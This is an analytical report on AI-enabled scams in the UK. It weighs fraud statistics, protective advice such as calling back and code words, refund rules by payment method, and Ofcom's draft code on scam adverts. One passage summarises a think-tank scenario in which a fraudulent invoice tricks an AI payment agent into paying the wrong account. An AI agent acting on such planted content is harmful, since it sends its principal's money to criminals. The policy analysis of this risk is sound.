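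The answer also depends on what counts as using AI. If it includes asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, the share of fraud involving AI may already be large. Frauds that would have failed without AI must be a much smaller group, and no British source has tried to count them.

Some of the fivefold rise is very likely real. Direct reports of all fraud grew by only 15% over a similar period, so a general increase in reporting cannot explain it. But victims had heard much more about deepfakes by 2026, and the new reporting service opened partway through the year. The police announcement does not explain how reports were classified as involving AI. If the new service prompts people to mention AI, that accounts for part of the rise.

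### Which scams grew

APP fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025, and the number of cases rose by 7%. But impersonation fraud cases fell by 11% and losses by 12%, according to UK Finance's press release (2026). The detailed figures from UK Finance's annual report are below.

| Type of APP fraud | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% | +26% |
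| Purchase | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% | +5% |
| Advance fee | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% | +38% |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £67.9m | £55.5m | -18% | -23% |
| Invoice and mandate | £43.1m | £41.3m | -4% | -2% |
| Romance | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% | +22% |
| Other impersonation | £37.2m | £36.9m | -1% | -7% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | £11.9m | £5.6m | -53% | -29% |
| All APP fraud | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% | +7% |

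The best statistical evidence that AI is adding to British losses is that they have grown largely in the types of fraud where fake videos, fake shops and false faces would be most useful. Investment fraud accounts for £63 million of the £92 million increase, and UK Finance says that adverts and social media posts are driving it. Investment fraud victims were also the most likely to mention AI to the police.

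This evidence is still indirect. UK Finance links the rise in advance fee fraud to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that do not exist, which a criminal can advertise with a copied photograph. People can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a fraud, so many of the cases banks recorded in 2025 began when AI tools were worse. The AI-linked losses that victims reported to the police rose by £8.4 million between the two financial years. Even if all that money went by bank transfer, it would account for only about 9% of the rise in APP losses.

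The Crime Survey is weaker evidence that AI is behind the growth in fraud. The latest increase it recorded came from bank and credit account fraud, which usually involves criminals using someone's card or account details. Criminals can use AI to write the messages that trick people into giving those details away, but they can also use a template.

The fall in impersonation fraud looks like strong evidence against a wave of scams using cloned voices. Banks recorded 29,406 cases of criminals posing as police or bank staff in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025, an 80% fall while voice cloning became cheap. UK Finance thinks publicity and the warnings customers see when they make a payment probably caused the fall.

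But criminals who pose as bank staff or police officers have little need for a cloned voice. UK Finance mentions utility companies and government departments in its description of "other" impersonation, but not scammers who pose as a victim's child in trouble. The figures therefore cannot show whether calls from fake relatives are rising or falling.

Two smaller categories are better tests of voice cloning. Banks recorded only 197 cases in 2025 in which criminals posed as a chief executive, where cloning ought to help because an employee may well recognise the real voice. Losses from telephone banking fraud, where criminals might use a clone to get through a bank's voice check, fell by 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance says voice recognition software still works well in telephone banking, though fewer people now bank that way. Even if every case in both categories had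 involved a cloned voice, the losses would have come to £13.5 million, about 1% of the year's total.

The figures for 2026 are less reassuring. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half, to £316 million, and cases by 25%. Lloyds (2026) reports that its impersonation cases fell by 3% in the year to June, but the average loss rose by 10% to £3,516. Cases in which fraudsters posed as bank staff or police officers rose by 18% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier. The long fall in that type of fraud may be ending, although this increase covers only one bank and one quarter.

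According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026), Cifas members filed more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year, and identity fraud rose by 9%. "False identity" cases fell by 35%, even though AI-generated faces and documents ought to make it easier to invent a person. Criminals may be finding it easier to use real people's details, or the fakes may have become good enough to pass the checks, in which case nobody would file a report.

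### Growth figures and headlines

Companies that sell fraud protection often publish much higher growth rates. UK Finance produced its annual report in partnership with two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin. Their joint foreword cites BioCatch data showing a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. It then describes criminals using AI and deepfakes, so a reader could easily mistake the 62% for a measure of AI fraud.

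It counts attempts of every kind, and the foreword attributes the rise to more "social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving away money or information. The data cover more than 100 million accounts, so the nine institutions must include some very large banks. But the foreword does not define an attempt or give the number of attempts in either year. Software that gets better at spotting suspicious activity will record more attempts even if criminals behave as before. APP cases in which the victim lost money rose by only 7% in the same year. Banks may have stopped many of the extra attempts, or BioCatch may have detected a larger share of all attempts.

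The police figure of 395% is more dramatic but also more useful, because the police published the starting number, 193 reports. A vendor's percentage without a starting number could describe a handful of cases or widespread crime across the country.

Press coverage has sometimes claimed more about AI than the data support. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports a 6% rise in Cifas cases in 2025, but the Cifas total does not separate AI from other methods. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports UK Finance's totals, which do not record AI use either.

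The worst example is *英媒：英国民众2026上半年因不法人士利用AI诈骗损失约6.6亿英镑* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Citing the Financial Times, it blames AI scams for all of the £660 million that Britain lost to payment fraud in the first half of 2026. More than half of that money was lost to unauthorised fraud, which includes purchases with stolen cards. The £660 million is nearly 70 times the losses that victims linked to AI in the whole of 2025-26.

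People who work on fraud give more cautious accounts. The National Assessment Centre judges it likely that the threat from fraud grew between 2023 and 2025, and says that criminals increasingly use generative AI. Open Banking (2026) reported in June on payments that customers make through apps connected to their bank accounts. It says banks thought fraud in these payments was becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and was growing roughly in line with the number of payments. This is anecdotal and covers only one way of paying, but it does not contradict the National Assessment Centre. If fraudsters mostly use AI to do things they already did by hand, it could spread through a large share of scams without causing a similar rise in losses.

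## Whether the protective steps work

Most of the steps NTS recommends against AI scams would work if people followed them, because they do not depend on noticing a fake. There is much less evidence that advice gets people to follow them. The fullest list of these steps is in the August 2026 factsheet by the Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams. The watchlist is a separate NTS document published about a month later, so its advice may differ.

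### Calling back and dialling 159

The factsheet's advice on a distressed call from a relative is to hang up and ring the relative on a number the family already has. A fraudster who has copied the relative's voice normally cannot answer the relative's phone. The Connecticut woman who avoided losing $25,000 took these steps.

Ringing the relative fails if they don't pick up, because the silence seems to confirm the caller's story. It is then worth ringing anyone else who might know where they are. Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother, got a call demanding a ransom for her 15-year-old daughter. The scam failed when she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*.

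The factsheet also recommends using a different phone, because criminals can sometimes keep the line open. On older landlines, hanging up did not end a call if the caller stayed on. A victim who then dialled the bank, perhaps after hearing a fake dial tone, would reach the same fraudster. AOL's *BT tackles 'no hang up' fraudsters* (2015) reported that BT finished cutting the delay before a line disconnects to two seconds in September 2015. TalkTalk had done so two years earlier, according to the legal news service Out-Law. A few landline networks had not finished by September 2015, but the trick is probably rare now. Using a second phone or waiting a few minutes takes little effort, so the advice is still reasonable.

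The factsheet recommends dialling 159 if a call seems to come from a bank. Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, phone companies and technology firms, launched the number in September 2021. People who dial it usually choose their bank from a menu and then reach its fraud team. They don't have to look up a number, so nobody can give them a false one. Criminals can fake the number that appears on the screen, so it doesn't confirm who is calling. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires phone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely show a UK landline number, but some still get through.

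The 159 service covers 99.2% of UK current accounts, according to Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls*. A few small banks and phone providers were not connected, so the factsheet's claim that 159 works "from any phone" is slightly overstated. MoneyWeek's *159* adds that callers pay for the call and that the service does not cover pension or investment companies. The service also does not help against a fake relative or a fake shop.

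People made more than 400,000 calls to 159 in 2025-26, and daily use rose by 29%, according to Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026). The document's savings figure of £4.5 million is only an illustration that assumes 1% of the calls each prevented a loss of £1,000. It also puts the average loss to bank impersonation at £8,800, so 159 would save as much by stopping about 510 of these frauds, or one for every 900 calls. Cases of criminals posing as bank staff or police fell by 80% between 2021 and 2025, almost exactly the period in which 159 has existed. But banks were also showing customers more warnings, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the fall was due to 159.

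Some banks let customers check a caller's identity without hanging up. In January 2026, Nationwide launched a "Call Checker" that confirms whether a caller is from the building society (Nationwide, 2026).

### Code words

A family code word works because a voice clone copies how someone sounds, not what they know. Hany Farid, one of the Berkeley researchers who tested voice clones, told Scientific American that he likes the idea because it is simple and hard to get around, provided people remember to ask for the word. He and his wife test each other occasionally because a rarely used word is easy to forget.

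Code words also leak. One of the magazine's editors suggested a question that only her family could answer, and a relative immediately posted the answer in a group text. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends sharing the phrase in person and changing it from time to time.

The bigger weakness is that a frightened parent may never ask for the agreed word. DeStefano asked a US Senate subcommittee how often anyone had stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity, and answered "more than likely, never". Fraudsters can also leave very little time to ask, as in the Brightwell case, where a "lawyer" took over from the crying daughter. And a real relative who has just been in a car crash may forget the word.

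Calling back is therefore the better test when the relative can be reached, and the code word is most useful when they can't. In a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 adults for Starling, 46% did not know voice-cloning scams existed, and about 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange (CNN, 2024). A code word would do little to protect that 8% unless they had already decided to insist on it.

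### Waiting an hour

The factsheet suggests a household rule of waiting an hour before answering any urgent request for money. This should work best against emergency calls and fake bank calls, which rely on panic, and it also gives people time to ring back or talk to someone. *'Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of UK scam victims paid within 30 minutes. An hour's wait would have interrupted all of those payments, but the people who pay that quickly are probably the least able to keep to such a rule.

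*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) describes the closest thing to a test of the pause, an experiment with a mock banking app. Almost 9,000 UK adults decided whether to pay three requests, for a new kitchen, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One request was fraudulent, and participants earned more if they refused it and paid the other two.

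With an app like those banks already used, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. Adding prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank cut this to about 10%. When the app also limited its warnings to risky payments, the share fell to 4%. Extra warning messages without the buttons reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%, to roughly one in six. They had no clear effect when the fraudulent payment came third, apparently because people had stopped noticing them.

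The version with the 4% rate also reduced genuine payments, from 57% to 50%. Akesson and colleagues think this overstates the drop to expect in practice, because they had told participants that some requests might not be legitimate. That warning could also have made the buttons look more effective than they would be in real life, where a caller may be telling the victim which one to press. The experiment also did not separate the effect of waiting from that of cancelling. Still, it suggests that a pause is more likely to work as a button on the payment screen than as a rule people have to remember.

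Waiting an hour does little against frauds that develop slowly. The woman who lost £140,000 to men she had met on Facebook kept paying even after her daughter found out. For romance fraud, the factsheet's rule never to send money to someone you have not met in person is better, because it works however convincing the video calls are.

### Checking by another route

For investments, the factsheet recommends checking the FCA's register of authorised firms and its warning list. Anyone who looked up Quantum AI after seeing the fake Starmer video in October 2025 could have found a warning that was already five months old. A scheme with a new name may not be on the warning list yet, so the register is the more useful check.

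Shoppers can also avoid copycats of a well-known shop by typing in the retailer's own web address, as long as they know the right one. Asking a chatbot for the address may lead them back to the copycat site.

A shopper cannot check a ghost store by contacting the genuine shop, because there isn't one. The email address on the site belongs to the seller, who will repeat the claim that Eileen and Patrick are retiring. A shopper can look for the business at Companies House or run its photographs through a reverse image search, as reporters have done. But few people will do that for a £40 dress, and a genuine company registration would not prove that the clothes were as described.

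None of these steps stops the direct debit scam, because the criminals use the cloned voice to deceive a company and the victim gets no suspicious request for money. The best defence is to refuse the "lifestyle survey" that comes first, and the factsheet advises caution with surveys. It also suggests asking the bank to switch off voice identification and checking credit reports, but an unauthorised direct debit would not normally appear on a credit report. The factsheet does not suggest checking bank statements, where the debit would appear.

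### Looking for glitches

Consumer advice differs on whether to look for faults in a video or voice. Which? lists poor lip-syncing, blurring and unnatural blinking as signs of a deepfake video. For phone calls, it passes on a suggestion from Vidby, an AI translation company, to laugh or ask the caller to sing in another language. The ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an American leaflet on an FBI website, similarly lists signs such as odd shadows, hair and teeth.

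The factsheet advises against relying on glitches to spot fakes, because the technology improves every few months and good fakes fool even experts. It tells readers to "judge the request" instead, and to treat urgency, secrecy and pressure not to check as the real warning signs. Age UK's *AI scams* takes much the same view. It says some fakes still contain mistakes, but asking someone on a video call to turn their head or wave a hand no longer exposes a false face.

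The laughter test has a similar problem, because a fraudster who uses software to change their voice as they speak can laugh at will. Which? also recommends a family password and contacting the relative another way, so the two sides differ mainly in how much they rely on glitches to spot a fake.

The best evidence for looking for glitches comes from *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of fake photographs of faces. People who learned to recognise typical faults got better at spotting the fakes, and the improvement lasted. Fakes from newer software were not always harder to detect. But the training worked better when it covered the faults of the particular software that had made the pictures than when it covered a general mixture. A list in a leaflet is closer to the general training, and someone who sees a fake Martin Lewis on Facebook won't know which program made it.

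Looking for glitches appears to work less well with voices. In the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, most listeners mistook six of the eight AI voices for human and five of the eight human voices for AI, so listening for oddities also made them doubt real people. The earlier experiments on cloned voices and fake videos also found that people often misjudge clips, even when they know that some are fake.

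The evidence favours the factsheet. An obvious glitch is a good reason to stop, but not noticing one doesn't mean it is safe to continue, and a list of glitches encourages people to think it does. Judging the request also works when an actor plays the "daughter" without using AI.

Shopping is the one large gap in the rule. A ghost store and an honest boutique can both ask £40 for a dress, so a buyer can't tell them apart by the request. A picture that looks AI-generated or appears on five other shops' sites may be the only clue the buyer has before paying.

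### What training and warnings change

People can learn to recognise a suspicious request, but they seem to forget quickly. Tattan-Birch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Love, Lies and Learning in Online Dating*, randomly assigned 4,201 UK adults to a game about romance scams, a written guide or a comparison group. Participants then answered messages in a simulated dating app. The results show the share of scam messages they handled correctly:

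| Group | Straight afterwards | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 85% | 75% |
| Written guide | 76% | 71% |
| Comparison group | 60% | 70% |

After four weeks, readers of the written guide, the closest of these to a factsheet, did hardly any better than the comparison group. Players of the game, who practised on simulated dates and got feedback, were still five points ahead. They were also more likely to encourage genuine matches, so the game did not make them suspicious of everyone.

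*Spot the Scam* (2026) found that neither reading about common features of scams nor learning them interactively made younger or older adults better at telling scam emails from genuine ones. Participants judged a set of emails before and after the training, and a comparison group received no training.

The largest recent trial tested training against phishing, in which criminals send messages that appear to come from a trusted source to get people to click a link or give away details. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

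The training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, but the content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. Staff who had just taken the hospital's separate, mandatory annual course on general security did no better than those who were overdue for it.

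One likely reason is that few people read the training pages. Over half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were given one but did not finish it, although those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Staff who completed several non-interactive pages failed more often, perhaps because only people who kept failing tests were shown several.

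*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study of a large company, also gave a training page to half of the participants who fell for a simulated email. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The study concluded that such training can have the opposite of its intended effect.

These trials are only a rough guide to how well the NTS advice works. They measured clicks on work emails, and most of the staff had not asked for the lesson. People who look up a scam factsheet are more likely to read it. Hanging up and dialling 159 is also easier to learn than recognising a suspicious email, because it requires no skill at detecting scams. None of the trials tested whether people remember to do this when they are frightened.

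NTS has little evidence of its own that the protective steps work. People can join its Friends Against Scams programme by watching an eight-minute video or attending a session online or in person. In 2021 the programme surveyed people who had completed the training and got 150 responses, although its savings figures suggest it had roughly 870,000 members. The programme reports a 20% increase in confidence in identifying scams. Its summary mentions no comparison group and no test of whether members could identify scams, so the survey does not show that the training works.

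The programme also says that each member saves the UK economy £59, or more than £51 million in total by the end of 2021. The summary does not explain where the £59 comes from. Friends Against Scams' *One million friends* announced that over a million people could now spot the signs of scams, but the programme had counted only how many had signed up or taken part.

Warnings may do more good when they go to people already known to be at risk. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (Preble and Langton, 2024) describes a randomised trial with older Americans who had paid money to mail scams. The US Postal Inspection Service wrote to some of them to warn that they had responded to a scam and might be targeted again. People who were sent the letter were less likely to become victims again than those who were not. Unlike the Friends Against Scams survey,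 this trial measured what people did.

Such trials are unusual. *Tackling Scams Against Older Adults*, published by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), reports that researchers found very little evaluation of fraud prevention for older adults. GASA's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults?* reports that the same researchers asked people who work in the field, who rated intervention by trained bank staff the most effective method. This is professional opinion, not a trial, but it fits with the banking app experiment, in which help also came at the moment of payment.

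Warnings can also harm people whom nobody ever tries to defraud, for example by teaching a widow to distrust her grandson's voice. The University of Portsmouth's *Research identifies hidden epidemic of fraud anxiety in adults living alone* (2025) describes a fear of fraud that affects the wellbeing of many older people, particularly women over 75. It calls for awareness campaigns to be tested for whether they work and whether they cause needless fear.

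### What a checker's answer means

Website checkers seem to avoid these problems, and Friends Against Scams includes Ask Silver's checker in its app. How much people can trust a checker's results depends on its error rates and on what share of the sites they check are fake.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 shopping sites are fake, and a checker catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real shops. It flags 18 fake sites and 49 real ones, so only 27% of the flagged sites are fake. The checker sounds very accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because real shops far outnumber fake ones.

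People are more likely to use a checker when something already looks suspicious. The second column below shows the results for the same invented checker if half of the 1,000 sites are fake.

| | 20 fakes in 1,000 | 500 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sites flagged | 18 | 450 |
| Real shops flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Share of flagged sites that are fake | 27% | 95% |
| Fake sites missed | 2 | 50 |
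| Share of cleared sites that are fake | 0.2% | 10% |

When half the sites are fake, a warning is almost certainly right, but one in ten sites the checker clears is fake. A shopper who already has doubts should therefore take a warning seriously and not be too reassured by a clean result.

Error rates for the checkers that NTS recommends do not seem to be public, so nobody can do this calculation for them. The rates probably also vary with the kind of shop. A genuine boutique that opened last month has a new web address and few reviews, much like a fake one. Software that searches for stolen card details or reports of missing goods may not flag a ghost store that does send out parcels.

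Deepfake checkers are harder to rely on, as the Kingston University team's trouble with the videos from Which? suggests. Research cited by Bhatti and colleagues found that software and people have similar weaknesses in detecting fake audio, so a clip that fools a listener may well fool the checker too.

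## Refunds, platform duties and enforcement

Whether scam victims get their money back depends mainly on how they paid. British refund rules do not distinguish between frauds that used AI and other frauds, so someone who sent money after watching an AI-generated video of Martin Lewis has the same rights as someone who paid the same way after answering a scam letter.

### Bank transfers

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The rules come from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the networks that carry payments between banks. They cover individuals, charities and very small businesses.

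The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) describes how a claim works. The victim reports the fraud to their own bank, which alerts the bank that received the money and decides whether to refund the victim. The victim's bank should normally finish within five business days, but it can pause the deadline while it waits for information and take up to 35. It can then recover half the refund from the receiving bank.

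The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it may refuse a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment. It can also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about the payment, but it has to prove the gross negligence. Neither the excess nor the negligence exception applies to customers who were vulnerable to the fraud because of their personal circumstances.

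The rules cover only transfers between UK accounts, so the woman who posted £10,000 in cash inside a hollowed-out book could not claim it back under them. Losses on transfers to foreign accounts, which are also excluded, rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*.

Cryptocurrency is probably the most important gap in refund protection for people who fall for deepfake adverts. If they move money to their own account at a crypto exchange and pay the fraudster from there, the bank does not have to refund them. They may still have a claim if the fraudster controlled the exchange account.

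### How much money comes back

In the first 18 months of the rules, banks returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). This figure excludes claims that banks rejected outright. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, so almost a third did not. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Most of the claims that did not qualify must have failed for other reasons, such as a bank deciding that the customer had a dispute with a seller.

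UK Finance's figure is lower because it counts all APP fraud, including international payments and fraud against larger companies. Its members returned £205.7 million, or 65% of losses, in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that an independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics also put the rate for all claims at 65%, up from 54%. The review found that results still depend partly on which bank the victim uses. For victims who don't yet know whether the rules cover them, 65% is probably the better guide.

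### Cards and direct debits

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable when a seller breaks a contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The buyer can go straight to the card company, even if the seller is abroad. The law covers items that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, and the £100 threshold applies to each item, not the whole order. Much of what ghost stores sell is too cheap to qualify, including the £40 dress that Justyne Gough bought.

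Chargeback covers debit cards and cheaper purchases. The buyer's bank asks the seller's bank to reverse the payment under the rules of the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. Buyers usually have 120 days to claim. Chargeback is not a legal right, and the seller can contest it.

The Direct Debit Guarantee entitles customers to a full and immediate refund from their bank if a company takes a payment in error, including one they never agreed to. It has no upper limit or deadline, which matters in the cloned-voice scam because victims may not notice a small monthly payment for years. The bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the company that collected it. The company may still pursue the customer for the money, and a recording of a cloned voice "agreeing" to the payment could make its claim harder to dispute.

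National Trading Standards advises online shoppers to pay by card or through a service such as PayPal, and to be suspicious of any seller who asks for a bank transfer. However, paying through an intermediary can break the link between buyer, seller and card company that a Section 75 claim needs. The buyer would then have to rely on the intermediary's protection scheme.

### Losing £400 in four ways

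The table below shows what someone could expect to get back after paying a fake shop £400 for one winter coat or losing £400 to a direct debit they never agreed to.

| How the £400 was paid | If no coat arrives | If a poor-quality coat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer to a UK account | £300 to £400, if the bank accepts that it was fraud | Possibly nothing, if the bank sees a dispute with the seller |
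| Debit card | £400, if the chargeback succeeds | £400, if the chargeback succeeds, but the buyer usually has to return the coat or try to |
| Credit card | £400 under Section 75 | Up to £400 under Section 75, if the coat is not as described |
| Unauthorised direct debit | £400 under the Direct Debit Guarantee | Not applicable |

The bank transfer refund is a range because banks can deduct an excess of up to £100, which matters more for small losses. TSB's customers lost an average of £175 to clothing scams by bank transfer, and a bank that deducted the full £100 would refund only £75 of that. If the buyer had spent the £400 on ten £40 dresses, Section 75 would not apply and a credit card would offer little more protection than a debit card.

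### Why a bad parcel can be worse than none

A buyer who paid by bank transfer may be less likely to get a refund if the shop sends something than if it sends nothing. The refund rules cover fraud but exclude what the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) calls civil disputes, in which a customer is unhappy with a genuine supplier. Under the PSR's *Supporting the identification of APP scams and civil disputes* (2024), if goods arrived but were faulty or not as described, a bank should lean towards treating the case as a civil dispute unless there is evidence that the seller intended to defraud the buyer.

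A lie by the seller is not enough on its own to support a fraud claim. The PSR gives the example of a new business that advertises itself as long established but does intend to supply the goods. A bank could easily apply that reasoning to C'est La Vie, which claimed 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter and did send customers some kind of jewellery. Sending a low-value item, such as a £5 cardigan from a warehouse in China, may therefore protect a ghost store from a fraud claim, as well as discouraging some customers from complaining.

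The buyer still has good arguments. The PSR defines an APP scam partly as a payment that reaches someone the customer did not intend to pay, and C'est La Vie's customers thought they were paying Eileen and Patrick. The PSR also warns banks that a fraudster may deliver something of little value to make a scam look legitimate. A bank has to show why it considers a claim a civil dispute, and it should take account of reviews and any information from trading standards. Hundreds of one-star reviews describing the same trick should help the buyer's claim.

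People who receive nothing are not guaranteed a refund either, since an honest business can also fail to deliver. But the man who ordered a storage unit from a site that copied the Keter brand would have a much simpler case, because the seller was plainly not the company he meant to pay.

Which? raised the wording about poor-quality goods when the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) consulted on its guidance, and the final wording is almost identical. Which? also argued that a Companies House entry is never enough to show that a company is legitimate, but the final guidance states only that registration alone "may not be enough". The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026, which may lead to clearer guidance on civil disputes. Decisions are due in May 2027.

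Buyers who paid by card can claim for goods that do not match their description without proving that the seller meant to defraud them. But posting goods back to China is slow and expensive, and buyers who give up at that stage may weaken a chargeback claim. Keeping the seller's emails helps, because a refusal to give a usable returns address is evidence that the buyer tried to return the goods.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

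The refund rules assume that a person decided to pay. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes what could happen when software decides instead. In its invented example, a small business lets an AI agent settle routine invoices, and a fraudster uses an invoice to trick the agent into paying the wrong account.

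The bank could argue that the business had authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. That would rule out a refund for an unauthorised payment. The APP rules cover fraud in which someone deceives a "consumer", but here the fraudster deceived only the software. The business could therefore have no right to a refund under either set of rules.

The same problem could arise if a shopping agent paid a copycat site. Few people seem to shop this way yet. The department store John Lewis says AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. It would be sensible to settle the question before many more people use them.

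### What platforms must do about fraudulent adverts

The Online Safety Act 2023 treats ordinary posts differently from paid adverts. Platforms must already prevent users from encountering fraudulent posts and quickly remove any that appear, as a minister explained in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). Ofcom has been able to enforce these duties since 17 March 2025. The duties should cover the videos of AI-generated craftspeople that Which? found, unless someone paid to promote them.

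The duties on paid adverts are not yet in force, which is a serious gap because most ghost stores and many investment scams seem to reach their victims through such adverts. Ofcom (2026) published a draft code in July with nearly 40 measures for the largest social media and search services. A social media platform qualifies if it recommends content to users and has 34 million UK users, or 7 million if they can also share or forward content. A search service qualifies if it has more than 7 million UK users.

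Under the draft code, platforms would have to:

- check that people who open advertising accounts work for the business they claim to represent;
- check that anyone advertising financial services has legal permission to do so;
- ban advertisers who post fraudulent adverts and stop them from returning;
- test their own AI tools for making adverts and fix weaknesses that fraudsters could exploit.

Ofcom says that no major platform currently takes all the measures in the draft. It expects the cost to be substantial but worthwhile, and estimates that victims lose over £200 million a year to scam adverts.

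The financial check looks the most promising. A sham investment scheme like Quantum AI has no authorisation to show, so the platform carrying its adverts would not need to detect the deepfake of Martin Lewis. Fraudsters may try to avoid the check by disguising their adverts as news stories, as they already do with the websites the adverts link to. The identity check should also make it harder to pose as Marks and Spencer in adverts. It would be less effective against ghost stores, because a seller who invents a boutique can truthfully claim to work for it.

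The code would not help shoppers whom a chatbot sends to a copycat site, since it excludes search results that nobody has paid for.

Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October 2026. Ofcom plans to publish its decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament must then approve the code. Ofcom could fine companies that break the rules up to £18 million or 10% of their global revenue, whichever is greater. Separate proposals will cover technology that automatically searches for fraudulent adverts.

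The Treasury and the Home Office, which published the government's Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029, backed Ofcom's proposals on 1 December, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, said the measures would help stop social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise", as Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* reported. The government's support does not bring the duties into force any sooner. Of the proposals, the testing of AI advert tools deals with AI most directly.

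### What NTS gains as a "trusted flagger"

As a trusted flagger, NTS should be able to get misleading adverts in Google's search results and on YouTube taken down faster. This does not help with Facebook and Instagram, where ghost stores such as Avery & Rose have advertised heavily. NTS has not published how many adverts it has reported to Google or how quickly they came down.

The draft code would make such arrangements compulsory. Ofcom's *Consultation at a glance* lists a dedicated reporting channel for trusted flaggers among the measures for both social media and search services. NTS would be an obvious candidate to use it. Platforms would also have to keep searchable libraries of adverts, which would help investigators find a seller's other adverts.

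Some of this already exists for ordinary posts. Browning (2024), in *Online Safety Act guidelines ‘far too weak’ for fraudsters*, reported that platforms would need a reporting channel for organisations with expertise in fraud. Faster reporting is useful, but someone still has to find each advert, and a seller can replace it within minutes.

### Sellers abroad

British enforcers can act against a foreign seller's website more easily than against the seller. To prosecute, they would have to identify the person running the shop, gather evidence from another country and bring the suspect to Britain. Few councils would attempt this over sales of a £40 dress, even if thousands of people had bought one.

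The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer and competition regulator, has stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine businesses that break consumer law up to 10% of their turnover without going to court, as Which?'s *Trading Standards in Crisis* explains. The law also applies to foreign businesses that target British consumers. But the CMA has said it will focus on the most egregious cases, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Britain.

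Enforcers therefore depend heavily on other companies. They can ask a web host to take a site down, and courts can order the removal of online content that breaks consumer law. This stops one shop, but the seller can open another under a new name.

NTS had more success against the loft insulation callers, whose phone provider cut them off. Payment companies may be best placed to do the same to fake shops, because a seller who keeps losing its card payment accounts will find it hard to trade.

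### The state of trading standards services

Local trading standards services have few staff for this work. In July 2024, Which? sent a freedom of information request to all 187 services in Great Britain, and all replied. The median budget was £2.04 per resident per year. Fourteen services had less than £1 and 12 had more than £5.

Staffing varied just as much, with 17% of services having fewer than two staff per 100,000 people and 57% having fewer than four. Enfield, a London borough with more than 300,000 residents, had the equivalent of 1.4 full-time staff, including administrative support.

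In 2023-24, about a third of services brought at most one criminal prosecution (36 brought none and 25 brought one), while West Sussex reported 159. Which?'s *Is trading standards doing enough to catch criminals?* acknowledges that officers have other ways to enforce the law, so a service with no prosecutions may still have been active. Even so, a team of one or two people probably could not investigate an online seller in Hong Kong as well as inspect local shops.

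Some services told Which? that they had given scams a lower priority. The most common priority was illegal tobacco, alcohol and vapes, while most of the complaints they received concerned fair trading, which includes misleading sellers. This may be partly because some national funding is specifically for tobacco and vapes.

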